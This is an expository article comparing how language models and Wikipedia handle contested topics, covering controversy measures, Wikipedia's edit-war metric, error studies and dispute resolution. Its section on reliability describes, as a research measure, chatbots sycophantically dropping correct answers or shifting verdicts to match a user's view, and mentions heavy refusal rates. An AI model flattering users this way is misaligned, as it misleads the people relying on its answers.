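# Language model reliability on contested topics, compared with Wikipedia

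## What makes a topic contested and what makes an answer reliable

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. It has more than 60 million articles in over 300 language editions, according to *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024). A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have looked up, so it is useful to know whether chatbots and Wikipedia fail on the same topics.

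A common rule of thumb is that Wikipedia is trustworthy on uncontroversial subjects, such as helium, and less so on disputed ones, such as the Arab-Israeli conflict. The reasoning is that editors who disagree can undo each other's work, so a reader may arrive when the page shows one faction's version. People repeat this rule more often than they test it, and the reasoning alone doesn't establish that Wikipedia is less accurate on disputed subjects.

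A topic is contested when sizeable groups of people publicly disagree about it. Language models learn from text in which people contradict each other, and their developers then train them further to give answers that raters like. Either of these might make a model worse on contested topics, even without editors fighting over a page as they do on Wikipedia. The model could be wrong more often, its confidence could match its accuracy less closely, or it could agree too readily with the user. A model can have one of these failures without the others. For example, it may answer correctly about vaccines when a neutral user asks, then give way when a sceptical user objects.

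### Open questions, politicised facts and value disputes

People disagree in public for different reasons, and the reason determines what a good answer would look like.

An open question is a factual question on which the relevant experts disagree. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) gives the causes of obesity and the health effects of vaping as examples. A politicised fact is a factual question that experts regard as settled but part of the public disputes. Evolution is the standard example. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017) draws on surveys in which 98% of the members of a large American scientific association said that humans and other living things have evolved over time, while 31% of US adults said that they have existed in their present form since the beginning. A value dispute is a disagreement about what is right or desirable, with no agreed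 correct answer, such as whether the law should permit euthanasia.

Philosophers of education have drawn much the same line, because teachers need to know which subjects to present as undecided. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Epistemic Criterion* summarises a version by the philosopher Emily Robertson, who starts from four conditions that the psychologist Edward Thorndike set out in 1937: people disagree, the parties are reasonably competent, the dispute is persistent and emotional, and it touches matters of public concern. A dispute that meets all four is maximally controversial. If the competence condition fails, the dispute is between experts and part of the public over a politicised fact. If experts disagree but nobody else feels strongly about it, the question, like many research questions, is open but not contested. Warnick and Smith object to the argument's next step, that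 if a question is settled, the teacher should endorse the answer. They think learning to be rational has too many sides for a question's status to dictate how someone should teach it.

Real topics mix these kinds of disagreement. People can accept everything physicists tell them about nuclear power and still disagree about whether it is worth the risk. Even an apparently factual answer may express a loyalty. The National Academies describe a 2012 survey in which 48% of respondents said it was true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. When the same statement began "according to the theory of evolution", 74% said it was true. Many of the people who reject evolution evidently know what the theory says.

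Benchmarks can also mix questions of fact with questions of value. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 Brazilian topics into 15 on values and politics, 6 on scientific consensus, 6 on philosophy and 11 on the economy. This is more careful than most benchmarks, but the values group includes both abortion and the death penalty and whether the attacks of January 8, 2023 in Brasília were an attempted coup, which is at least partly a question of fact. An average over the group therefore doesn't measure value disputes alone.

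Graders can score an answer's accuracy against expert consensus only when the topic is a politicised fact. An open question has no agreed answer, but a grader can still check whether a reply correctly reports that experts disagree and whether it describes individual studies correctly. In a value dispute, a grader can't score the verdict for accuracy. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) states that a question that depends anywhere on contested values has no single objective answer. A grader can, however, check the facts in the answer, such as whether murders rose after a country abolished the death penalty, and how the verdict changes when a different person asks.

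### Measuring how contested a topic is

The direct way to measure whether a topic is contested is to ask people. In *Controversy in Context*, Sznajder, Gera and colleagues (2019) took 3,561 subjects whose Wikipedia pages were under edit protection, a restriction on who may change them, and asked at least ten crowd workers per subject whether people were "likely to argue about" it. The votes gave each subject a score from 0 to 10. Agreement between pairs of raters was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people agree moderately about what is contested.

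*DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023) rated individual questions from the website Quora instead of whole subjects. Five annotators judged how likely each question was to provoke strong emotion and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions on it. A question counted as highly controversial only if it averaged at least 4.0 on both ratings, and 2,281 of 29,201 did. Agreement between annotators was weak, at about 0.35. Using both ratings separates "Does God exist?" from a question like which breed of dog is most cheerful, where opinions differ but provoke little emotion. Rating individual questions also matters because a study that labels whole topics will count an easy question with an undisputed answer, such as what year a country legalised abortion, as contested.

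Opinion polls offer a measure that is easier to interpret. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* defines contention as the chance that two randomly chosen people in a population disagree, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a two-sided question where a share *p* of people take one side, this is 4*p*(1 − *p*). The 2016 vote on British membership of the European Union, which split 51.9% to 48.1%, scores 1.00. Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, scores 0.16 on the same question. The evolution figures above give roughly 0.08 for the scientists and 0.86 for the public, counting everyone else as the other side. A gap that large between experts and the public is a reasonable working test for a politicised fact. The two groups were about equally divided on fracking and offshore drilling.

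Contention does not measure how much a dispute matters. A viral photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as white scored 0.88, about the same as the 2016 US presidential election among people who voted for either of the two main candidates.

Ratings and polls cost money, so researchers increasingly use a language model to assign the labels. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 to generate controversial and uncontroversial topics for four countries, then checked the labels with 562 human annotators, who did rate the first set as more controversial. This check is important because model and human ratings can differ widely. Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score their questions from 1 to 5 before any human saw them, and drew most of their sample from the questions it scored 4 or 5, some 24,400 in all.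 Fewer than one in ten of those can have met the human threshold. The two scales differ, but people clearly found little controversy in many questions that the model scored as controversial. Using one model's controversy labels to test another model is also somewhat circular.

Wikipedia has its own labels for contested topics. Its editors keep a list of controversial issues, which *What did Elon change?* (2025) used to select 2,056 articles for comparing Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok. Wikipedia also formally designates some subjects as "contentious topics". *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) explains that these subjects have heightened levels of disruptive editing and that administrators may impose extra restrictions on them. Someone has to notice the trouble before either label is applied, but the edit history preserves every version of every article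 whether or not anyone has noticed.

### The controversy measure M

The best-known way to analyze an article's edit history comes from *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011). It uses reverts, which are edits that undo another editor's changes. A program can find reverts in any language without interpreting the text, because if a new version of an article is identical to an earlier one, someone has undone every change in between.

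Counting reverts is not enough to measure how contested an article is, because most reverts repair vandalism. Among the team's hand-picked test articles, the peaceful page on Benjamin Franklin had 1,754 reverts visible in its text, while the page on Gdańsk, which had a real edit war, had 664. The team therefore refined the count in four steps.

1. They keep only mutual reverts, where each of two editors has undone the other at some point. Vandals seldom come back to fight.
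2. They weight each such pair by experience. Every editor has a number *N*, the total edits he or she has made to that article, and the pair counts for the smaller of the two numbers. A clash between two veterans weighs a lot; a clash between a veteran and a newcomer weighs almost nothing.
3. They drop the heaviest pair, so that a private feud between two people does not make an article look like a battlefield.
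4. They multiply the sum by *E*, the number of editors who have ever taken part in a mutual revert. As they put it, "the larger the armies, the larger the war".

With *N*ᵈ for the reverted editor's edits and *N*ʳ for the reverter's, the formula is

$$M = E \times \sum_{(N^d,\,N^r)\,<\,\max} \min(N^d, N^r)$$

where the note under the sum excludes the heaviest pair.

In an invented example, Anna has made 200 edits to an article on a disputed border town, Ben 120, Carla 80, Dov 40 and an anonymous vandal 2.

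| Pair | Did each revert the other? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | yes | 120 (heaviest pair, dropped) |
| Anna and Carla | yes | 80 |
| Ben and Dov | yes | 40 |
| Anna and the vandal | yes | 2 |
| Carla and Dov | no, only Carla reverted Dov | does not count |

The remaining weights add up to 122. Five people have taken part in mutual reverts, so *M* = 5 × 122 = 610. If a sixth editor with 60 edits traded reverts with Carla, the sum would rise to 182, *E* to 6, and *M* to 1,092. *M* would have been zero if Anna and Ben had been the only editors reverting each other.

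Sumi and colleagues read random samples of 30 English articles at various levels of *M* to see how many were controversial. They judged 8 of the 30 controversial at a score of 50, 16 at 560, 18 at 1,000 and 29 at 5,600. High scores are therefore a more reliable sign of controversy than middling ones like the invented article's 610, where only about half of articles are controversial. Among the 30 top-scoring articles in each of five languages, an average of 95% were controversial, compared with 89% for a count of the warning tags that editors attach to disputed pages. Measuring how many disputes *M* misses is harder because it would take tens of thousands of manual judgements.

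Projecting from the samples, the team estimated that about 24,000 of the 3 million articles in the English Wikipedia of November 2009, less than 1%, were candidates for serious conflict. *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues, 2012) found a similarly steep distribution in data from a few months later. About 84,000 articles had an *M* above zero, about 12,000 were above 1,000, and fewer than 100 were above a million. These figures are old, and they count every article equally, so one on a village in Moravia has the same weight as the one on Jesus. Heavily edited articles are also heavily read, so disputed pages surely account for more than 1% of reading.

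*The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2014) then ranked articles by *M* in ten language editions and sorted the top 100 in each by subject. Politics made up 25% of the thousand articles, places 17%, religion 15%, science and technology 7%, and sport 6%. Homeopathy and Jesus were in the top 100 in English, German, French and Spanish, but 67 of the 100 English articles appeared on none of the other three lists, and football clubs dominated the Spanish list.

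The English top ten mixes different kinds of topics. It includes global warming, a politicised fact, circumcision, which is largely a value dispute, and, near the top, a list of a professional wrestling company's employees, which is neither. *M* measures conflict between editors, which overlaps with public disagreement but is not the same thing, and is not by itself evidence that an article contains errors. Thresholds also do not carry over between papers. The 2014 chapter describes *E* as the total number of editors of the article, which would change the border-town page's 610 to 6,100 if 50 people had edited it.

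Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to sources in *Contested Citations*. They looked for scientific publications that at least two editors had added and removed three or more times within a week. They found 2,221 such episodes, and the social sciences and humanities were more prone to them than other fields.

### What makes an answer reliable

Accuracy is the share of answers or statements that are correct according to a stated reference. Each accuracy figure needs a named reference because agreement with the expert consensus and agreement with Wikipedia are different tests.

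Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. Researchers measure the mismatch with a single number, the calibration error. The confidence may be a figure in the model's answer or one that researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Hedging, by contrast, is wording that marks a claim as uncertain or disputed, and a model can hedge even on claims it always gets right.

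Consistency means giving the same answer when the wording, the language or the asker changes. Moore and colleagues compare answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. A model can be consistent while repeatedly giving a wrong answer or refusing to answer. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025), a case study on North Korea, reports a consistency score of 0.92 for Google's Gemini, which refused to answer 40% of the time.

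Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards the view the user has expressed. It is fairly easy to detect on factual questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user pushes back. For opinions, the same study uses an existing test that measures how often the model agrees with the user, but agreement isn't always sycophancy, since the model might have held that opinion anyway. Nogueira and colleagues address this by running each conversation three times, with a simulated user who is for the claim, one who is against it and one who is undecided. The model has a position if its verdict stays the same, and is sycophantic if the verdict changes to match the user's view.

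A base model is trained only to predict text. When asked a question, it may write more questions instead of answering, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* had to filter such responses out of its results. Preference tuning is further training that makes a base model more like an assistant. Human or AI raters say which answers they prefer, and the training rewards the model for producing similar ones.

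### Factors that can pass for an effect of contestedness

A model may do worse on a set of contested questions than on a set of uncontested ones for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

Difficulty is the first possible explanation for unreliable answers on contested topics. Judging what a minimum wage does to employment means weighing conflicting studies, which would be hard even if nobody cared about the result. But many contested questions are easy, including whether the Earth is flat, which Nogueira and colleagues include among their topics. A question about the melting point of an obscure alloy is difficult even though the answer is undisputed. A fair comparison therefore needs contested and uncontested questions of similar difficulty.

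However, contested topics are seldom obscure, and models learn best what appears often in their training data. Yang and colleagues review earlier research that strongly links an article's popularity to controversy. Studies often take contested topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and choose uncontested ones at random, as Sznajder and colleagues did for two of their datasets. That was reasonable for predicting controversy from the surrounding text, which was their purpose. But a test of accuracy built the same way would compare famous subjects with obscure ones, which could hide a real weakness on contested topics.

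The effect of recency is difficult to separate from that of controversy, because people often argue about recent news. A model's training text stops at some date, and facts change afterward. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found lower factual consistency on fast-moving subjects such as housing costs and abortion access, and also on politically contested ones such as crime by immigrants. Abortion access is both fast-moving and contested, and the scores don't show which property lowered consistency.

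Models are also trained on far more text in English than in most other languages, and they tend to behave better in English. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compared languages with plentiful training text to languages with little or none, and found a gap in sycophancy that was about the same size for neutral and controversial topics. A study that tested models on local political disputes in Hindi and on chemistry in English could easily mistake that gap for an effect of politics.

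## How Wikipedia's accuracy varies by subject

Researchers and journalists have counted errors in Wikipedia since its early years, nearly always one subject at a time. The counts don't follow the rule of thumb, which predicts few errors in chemistry and many in politics. But they are hard to compare, because each study checked Wikipedia against a different standard, and some counted missing information as an error.

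### Science

In December 2005, when Wikipedia was four years old, the news staff of the journal Nature published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a comparison with Encyclopaedia Britannica. They took entries on 50 topics from across the sciences from both websites and sent each pair to an expert who did not know which site each entry came from. In the 42 usable reviews, the staff counted 162 factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry against three. The experts also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

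A few bad entries could move these totals. A historian of science found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev and 8 in Britannica's, so this one topic accounts for 11 of the 39 faults that separate the two encyclopedias. Some of the errors were tiny, such as calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th.

Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called for a full retraction of Nature's study. Several of its objections concern the texts Nature gave the experts. The reviewer on lipids received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, then listed omissions that the rest of the article covered. The "article" on the aldol reaction, a way of joining carbon compounds, combined passages from two Britannica articles with a linking clause that Nature's staff apparently wrote. The entry on ethanol came from an edition for younger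 readers.

Britannica also complained that Nature took the experts' word for what was an error. One of them marked the spelling of the Italian town Crotone as wrong when it was right. Another wanted the article on an early stone-tool industry to say "Homo heidelbergensis" instead of "early Homo sapiens". Britannica replied that specialists disagree about how to classify those fossils. If so, at least one of the 123 faults was a disputed classification rather than a clear error.

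Nature (2006) refused to retract the comparison. The editors replied that they had compared websites, and that searching Britannica's site for the chosen topics had produced the student and yearbook entries. They had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to keep the lengths comparable. They admitted that they had not checked the experts' claims, but since the experts did not know which encyclopedia each text came from, their mistakes should not have favoured either side. They added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points the experts had raised.

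Concealing the source answers the complaint about mistaken experts but not the one about excerpts, because reviewers would fault a shortened entry for omissions whether or not they knew where it came from. Nature did not show that the shortening hurt both encyclopedias equally. Wikipedia's science entries in 2005 probably had somewhat more faults than Britannica's, and the true gap may have been larger than a third. All the topics were scientific, and the count did not separate disputed ones from the rest, so it provides a baseline for science but does not measure accuracy on disputed topics.

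### Medicine and drugs

Two studies of Wikipedia's medical articles came to opposite conclusions in 2014.

*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) found that drug information in the German Wikipedia was 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete when compared with two German textbooks. The researchers randomly chose 100 drugs from a list of 300 that medical students in Munich learn about. They then searched Wikipedia for the statements that appeared in both textbooks about what each drug treats, how it works, its side effects, how the body processes it and when doctors should not prescribe it. Completeness was only 68.0% for how the body processes a drug. A check of 50 drugs in the English Wikipedia against two English-language textbooks found similar accuracy and 93.1% completeness.

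Hasty and colleagues compared Wikipedia's articles on the ten most expensive medical conditions in the United States with peer-reviewed literature, and reported significant disagreement in nine of them. The press took this to mean that up to 90% of Wikipedia's medical content was wrong, according to Heilman and Furst in *Is Wikipedia's Medical Content Really 90% Wrong?* Both edit Wikipedia's medical articles, so they had a stake in the argument, but their description of the method is useful. Ten osteopathic students or residents read two articles each, so every article had two readers. Each reader listed the article's factual assertions and searched for every one in a peer-reviewed source. The two readers often disagreed about what the assertions were, and one sometimes listed nearly twice as many as the other. In 37% of cases they disagreed about whether the literature supported an assertion.

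Hasty and colleagues also used the wrong statistical test. McNemar's test is for paired yes-or-no results, such as whether each of 100 patients improved on drug A and on drug B. They had only one result per assertion, which was whether it matched the literature. *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, Chen's letter to the journal, illustrates the error with one set of assertions about osteoarthritis.

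| | Matched the literature | Did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Reviewer 2 | 19 | 13 |

McNemar's test ignores two of these four numbers and compares the other two, here the first reviewer's 4 failures with the second reviewer's 19 matches. The difference looks significant, with a p-value of 0.003. If the second reviewer's row comes first, the test compares 13 with 9 instead, and the p-value becomes 0.522, which is far from significant, even though the Wikipedia article is the same. In *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, another letter under the same heading, Gurzell reproduced 29 of the study's 30 p-values by deliberately making this mistake. The finding about nine out of ten articles therefore has no basis.

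Chen calculates from the raw counts that between 65.9% and 91.0% of the assertions in each article matched the literature, with an average of 78.3%. That is far below the 99.7% that Kräenbring and colleagues found, probably mostly because the two studies used different standards. Kräenbring and colleagues used only what two textbooks agreed on, which was 55% of the German textbook material, so their test left out much of what pharmacologists might argue about. Hasty's readers compared Wikipedia with whichever paper they happened to find. A correct sentence could fail because the reader had found no paper on the point, or had found one that contradicted it, since medical papers often disagree.

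Heilman and Furst give an example from Hasty's discussion of the study. He said Wikipedia was wrong to recommend that doctors check blood pressure three times before diagnosing hypertension, because he thought two checks were right. The Wikipedia article cited the official guidelines for England and Wales, which supported three.

Accuracy findings also depend on which articles a study selects. Fraser, in *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, objects that Hasty and colleagues used the article on lung cancer to represent cancer and the one on depression to represent mental disorders. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?* compares the Munich result from Kräenbring and colleagues with a 2023 study of 100 chemotherapy drugs, which rated nearly two-thirds of the articles as poor, and attributes the difference to sampling. Chemotherapy drugs are more specialised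 than the ones every medical student learns, but the two studies also measured different things. The 2023 study marked articles down for leaving out basic information, such as how doctors administer the drug, while the Munich study scored omissions separately from errors.

Other comparisons also depend heavily on whether omissions count as errors. In one, the professional database Medscape answered 82.5% of questions about drugs and Wikipedia answered 40%, although Wikipedia contained few factual errors. Many of the missing answers were dosages. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* points out that Wikipedia's style manual discourages editors from giving dosages, partly because someone could tamper with the number and harm a reader.

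### History, biography and politics

The historical studies are older and smaller. In *Can History Be Open Source?* (2006), the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared Wikipedia's biographies of 25 Americans with those in Microsoft's Encarta and in American National Biography Online, a scholarly reference work. He found clear factual errors, mostly small, in four of the 25, and called Wikipedia "surprisingly accurate" on names, dates and events. Some of the errors were popular myths. An encyclopedia that anyone can edit is likely to repeat such myths, because most editors believe them too and so don't challenge them. Rosenzweig's main complaints were about dull writing and a failure to separate important details from trivial ones.

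In 2008, Lucy Holman Rector compared nine of Wikipedia's historical articles with three other reference works. She put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, against 95% to 96% for the others, and found inaccuracies in eight of the nine articles. That is the worst result for any subject here apart from Chen's recalculated 78%. But nine articles are too few to judge Wikipedia's coverage of history as a whole, and Wikipedia has changed a great deal since 2008.

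*Wikipedia as a Data Source for Political Scientists* (2011), by the political scientist Adam Brown, reviewed thousands of articles on American candidates, elections and officeholders. When an article existed, it was almost always accurate, but omissions were common, especially on older and more obscure topics. The rule of thumb, if it held for whole subjects, would predict that politics does worst of all. These articles are an easy test of that prediction, because who ran for an office and who won it are mostly matters of record, which give editors little to argue about. An article on whether a governor's tax cuts helped the economy would be a harder test.

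*Wikipedia and Westminster* (Agarwal, Redi and colleagues, 2020) measured sourcing, not accuracy, on the pages of all 650 members of the House of Commons elected in 2017. A trained model scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to need a citation, and the team checked how many of the sentences scoring above 0.5 had one. On the average page about 83% did, a higher share than on the English Wikipedia as a whole and comparable to its articles on medicine and biology. The share did not differ significantly between parties.

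The variation within pages is more relevant to contested topics. Sentences about an MP's early life and career lacked a citation most often, 18% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% in the sections on expenses, political views and controversies. People are most likely to fight over those last three sections, and all the sections come from the same set of pages, so the comparison is fairer than one between politics and chemistry. It suggests that editors source disputed statements more carefully. The difference could also arise because newspapers write more about MPs' scandals than about their school days, which makes citations for scandals easier to find. A sentence with a citation can still be wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy directly.

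### Errors found with language models

Most of these samples are small because experts are expensive. Language models can check far more text, as long as someone verifies their accuracy.

*AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) describes an experiment by a Wikipedia editor with more than twenty years' experience. Every day for a month, he asked ChatGPT to find at least one error in that day's featured article, one of the 0.1% of articles that have passed Wikipedia's strictest review. He checked each supposed error himself and confirmed at least one in 28 of the 31 articles.

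Many of the errors were mundane. An apparent vandal had changed a New York skyscraper's number of floors in 2020, and the wrong figure had stayed for five years. Another article converted 5 miles to 10 kilometres. A hidden caption placed a volcano on the border between Bolivia and Chile in Bolivia. Wikipedia's software, rather than a nationalist editor, seems to have generated that caption. ChatGPT also made mistakes. In one case it wrongly flagged a video game's sales figure as unsupported by its source.

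The 90% figure is the share of articles with at least one error. A long article contains hundreds of statements, so nearly all of them could be true. The result also depends on one person's judgment of every case. Still, the experiment is good evidence that careful review leaves errors behind, even on uncontroversial subjects.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring a rate. They looked for contradictions within Wikipedia, which doesn't require choosing an outside standard. If one article gives an architect's age as 29 in 1936 and another says he was born in 1902, at least one of them is wrong.

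People are good at judging whether two passages conflict, but finding the conflicting passage is difficult because it could be anywhere among millions of pages. The team therefore built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model alternates between searching and reasoning.

1. A model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single claim and make sense on their own.
2. For a given fact, CLAIRE searches all of Wikipedia, including tables, for related passages. It retrieves 15 per search and can take up to ten steps, using what it has found to decide what to look for next.
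3. If it meets two people or places with similar names, it gathers more information to tell them apart. If it meets an unfamiliar term, such as a tie-break rule in tennis, it asks a language model to explain it.
4. It gives the fact a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that something else in Wikipedia contradicts it, along with the evidence.
5. A person reads the evidence and decides.

The last step is essential. The best version of the system scored 75.1% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This means it scores a contradicted fact higher than an uncontradicted one about three times in four. It often confuses people who share a name, and it can mistake a rounded number for a conflicting one.

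To estimate how common contradictions are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence). Across the whole encyclopedia, that range corresponds to between 38 million and 122 million contradicted facts. The team calls 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions, but because of sampling error, the true share could be as low as 1.6% if CLAIRE missed none.

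The share of facts that are false may differ from the share that are contradicted. When two articles disagree, the sampled fact may be the correct one, which would make the error rate lower. But the count misses errors that no other article contradicts and errors that several articles repeat, which would make the error rate higher. These could easily include the popular myths that Rosenzweig noticed.

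The team also built WikiCollide, a collection of 955 checked facts from some 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. About 35% of these facts are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia, but the share is that high only because the team first filtered out most of the consistent facts. The collection is therefore more useful for showing what kinds of contradictions exist than how common they are. Numbers account for 54.7% of the contradictions, and in 23.0% the two figures differ by just one unit, often a year. Another 17.5% are logical conflicts, and 10.6% come from different definitions of a term. Most of the contradictions look like the result of carelessness or different sources rather than past disputes between editors.

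Semnani and colleagues do give a breakdown by subject for their random sample, and at first sight it supports the rule of thumb.

| Subject | Reported inconsistency figure |
|---|---|
| History | 17.7% |
| Everyday life | 16.9% |
| Society and social sciences | 14.3% |
| Technology | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 5.6% |

These numbers are difficult to interpret. All five are above the overall rate of 3.3%, which is possible only if the other subjects had very few contradictions. The paper's text calls the figures rates, but its appendix describes them as covering "potentially inconsistent claims", so they may include flags that people later rejected. The chart's caption describes a distribution across topics, which would mean that 17.7% of the inconsistencies were in history, not that 17.7% of historical facts were inconsistent. The paper does not give the number of facts sampled in each subject,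 so readers cannot check which interpretation is correct. With only 44 flagged facts in total, each figure must also be based on only a few cases.

If history really does have three times the rate of contradictions that mathematics has, the reason may be repetition rather than dispute. The date of a battle may appear in articles on the war, the general, the town and the regiment, and these can disagree. Many mathematical results appear in only one or two places, so the same number of mistakes would produce fewer detectable contradictions. Semnani and colleagues report that the most common type of contradiction in history articles is a numerical discrepancy, which fits this explanation better than one about editors with opposing views.

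### What the subject figures can say about contested topics

No published study appears to have sampled Wikipedia articles by how contested they are and then checked them for errors. Subject is a poor substitute for contestedness because most of history is undisputed, while the most contested articles include global warming and homeopathy, which would be classed as science and medicine.

The existing samples also contain too few contested articles to measure their accuracy separately. If about 0.8% of articles are in serious conflict, as Sumi and colleagues estimated, 700 facts drawn at random would include about six from such articles, or somewhat more if those articles are longer than average. Finding zero or one contradictions among six facts would be very weak evidence about the accuracy of contested articles. If contested articles had twice the usual rate of contradictions, 6.6% instead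 of 3.3%, a study would need roughly 700 facts each from contested and uncontested articles to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Such a study would also need to match the two groups for fame, since Brown found that prominent topics were covered better. Choosing what to count would be harder. On open questions, checkers would have to avoid treating one paper as the answer, as Hasty did, or discarding every point of disagreement, as Kräenbring and colleagues did. CLAIRE would help only a little, because Semnani and colleagues treat legitimate differences of scholarly interpretation as false alarms. That makes sense for finding mistakes, but an article that reports only one side of a dispute could pass unflagged. On value disputes, checkers would also need a way to judge whether the article had left out an important argument.

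Wikipedia's articles on contested topics could be more or less accurate than its articles on obscure ones. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, two students made up a Scottish inventor of the electric toaster, and their hoax survived on Wikipedia for nearly a decade. Few people had any reason to question it. A false statement about Donald Trump would attract attention much sooner, and only people with accounts at least a month old and 500 previous edits can change his page. But the people watching a disputed page may also want it to favour their side, so whether the extra attention improves the article depends on how they settle their disagreements.

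## What disputes between editors do to Wikipedia articles

### How a disputed claim moves through Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors settle disagreements in stages, most of which can remove a true statement as easily as a false one. Suppose Anna, the editor in the border-town example, adds that soldiers killed 300 civilians in the town in 1944, and cites a local historian. Ben thinks the number was about 40 and deletes her sentence.

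*Content Volatility of Scientific Topics in Wikipedia* (Wilson and Likens, 2015) describes the usual cycle as "bold, revert, discuss". Wikipedia encourages people to make changes without asking first and lets anyone undo them, so an editor who makes a change and another who reverts it have both followed the rules. The two are then supposed to discuss the change on the article's talk page, a public page for debating its content.

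Reverting an edit is the fastest way to remove an error, but editors can just as easily revert a true statement they dislike. In 2015 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested this by adding positive and negative facts, all from reliable sources, to the biographies of US senators. Other editors removed the negative facts more often and sooner. This difference did not appear in the biographies of retired and dead senators, which suggests that people with a stake in the sitting senators' reputations were removing the negative facts.

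No editor may revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours. This rule slows Anna and Ben down, but the side with more editors can still revert more often. If Ben has two allies, his side can make nine reverts a day to Anna's three.

*The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that editors arguing on talk pages most often cite two policies. "Neutral point of view" requires an article to include every significant view that reliable sources report. "No original research" bars editors from adding their own findings, so Ben can't settle the death toll by visiting an archive himself.

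Requiring sources probably removes more errors than any other step, because Anna has to produce something Ben can check. It also shifts the dispute to which sources are reliable. If Ben convinces other editors that the local historian is partisan, they will remove the figure of 300 from the article even if it is right.

Anna and Ben may also compromise. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, recount an earlier case in which two camps fought over gun control. Neither persuaded the other, but they agreed on wording for each point of view. That is a good result for a dispute over values, but in a dispute over a death toll, giving 40 and 300 equal space would mislead readers if historians have settled on 300.

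If the reverts continue, administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can protect the page. Semi-protection keeps out anonymous and very new editors, and full protection keeps out everyone except administrators. Both stop vandals, but full protection also freezes whichever version is there at the time. Shi and colleagues found that articles with a history of protection had lower quality grades than otherwise similar articles, and concluded that restricting who can edit does harm. But administrators protect pages that already have problems, and those problems may explain the lower grades.

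Anna can also open a request for comment, which invites editors outside the dispute to give their views, usually for about a month. Someone uninvolved can then decide what the consensus is. The request is Anna's best chance if Ben's friends outnumber hers on the talk page. But the newcomers may know nothing about 1944, in which case they will depend on Anna's and Ben's accounts of the sources.

Yasseri and colleagues' 2012 study of edit wars found that editors can often reach agreement in a reasonable time, even on controversial articles. The longest wars often ended because someone from outside intervened, one side gave up, or one group outnumbered the other. These reasons are unrelated to the merits of the arguments, so they don't favour the more accurate version.

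### Frequent edits and accuracy

Gene Likens, one of the scientists who discovered acid rain, noticed that other people kept undoing corrections to Wikipedia's acid rain article. In *Can you trust Wikipedia for science facts?*, he told the Cary Institute that the edits produced "egregious errors" on a subject that scientists don't consider controversial. He and Adam Wilson compared edit histories from June 2003 to July 2012 for three politically disputed scientific topics and four that are not politically disputed.

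| Article | Politically disputed? | Edits per day | Words changed per day with an edit | Views per day | Edits per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | yes | 1.9 | 111 | 15,549 | 1.2 |
| Evolution | yes | 1.3 | 142 | 6,260 | 2.1 |
| Acid rain | yes | 0.5 | 36 | 2,954 | 1.7 |
| General relativity | no | 0.4 | 20 | 2,060 | 1.9 |
| Continental drift | no | 0.3 | 24 | 1,335 | 2.2 |
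| Heliocentrism | no | 0.3 | 25 | 1,026 | 2.9 |
| Standard model of physics | no | 0.2 | 9 | 1,202 | 1.7 |

Each disputed article had more and larger edits than any undisputed article. Wilson and Likens concluded that this pace of editing makes it hard for experts to monitor an article, "to the possible detriment of scientific accuracy". They also warned that two students could look up the same controversial topic seconds apart and read opposite things.

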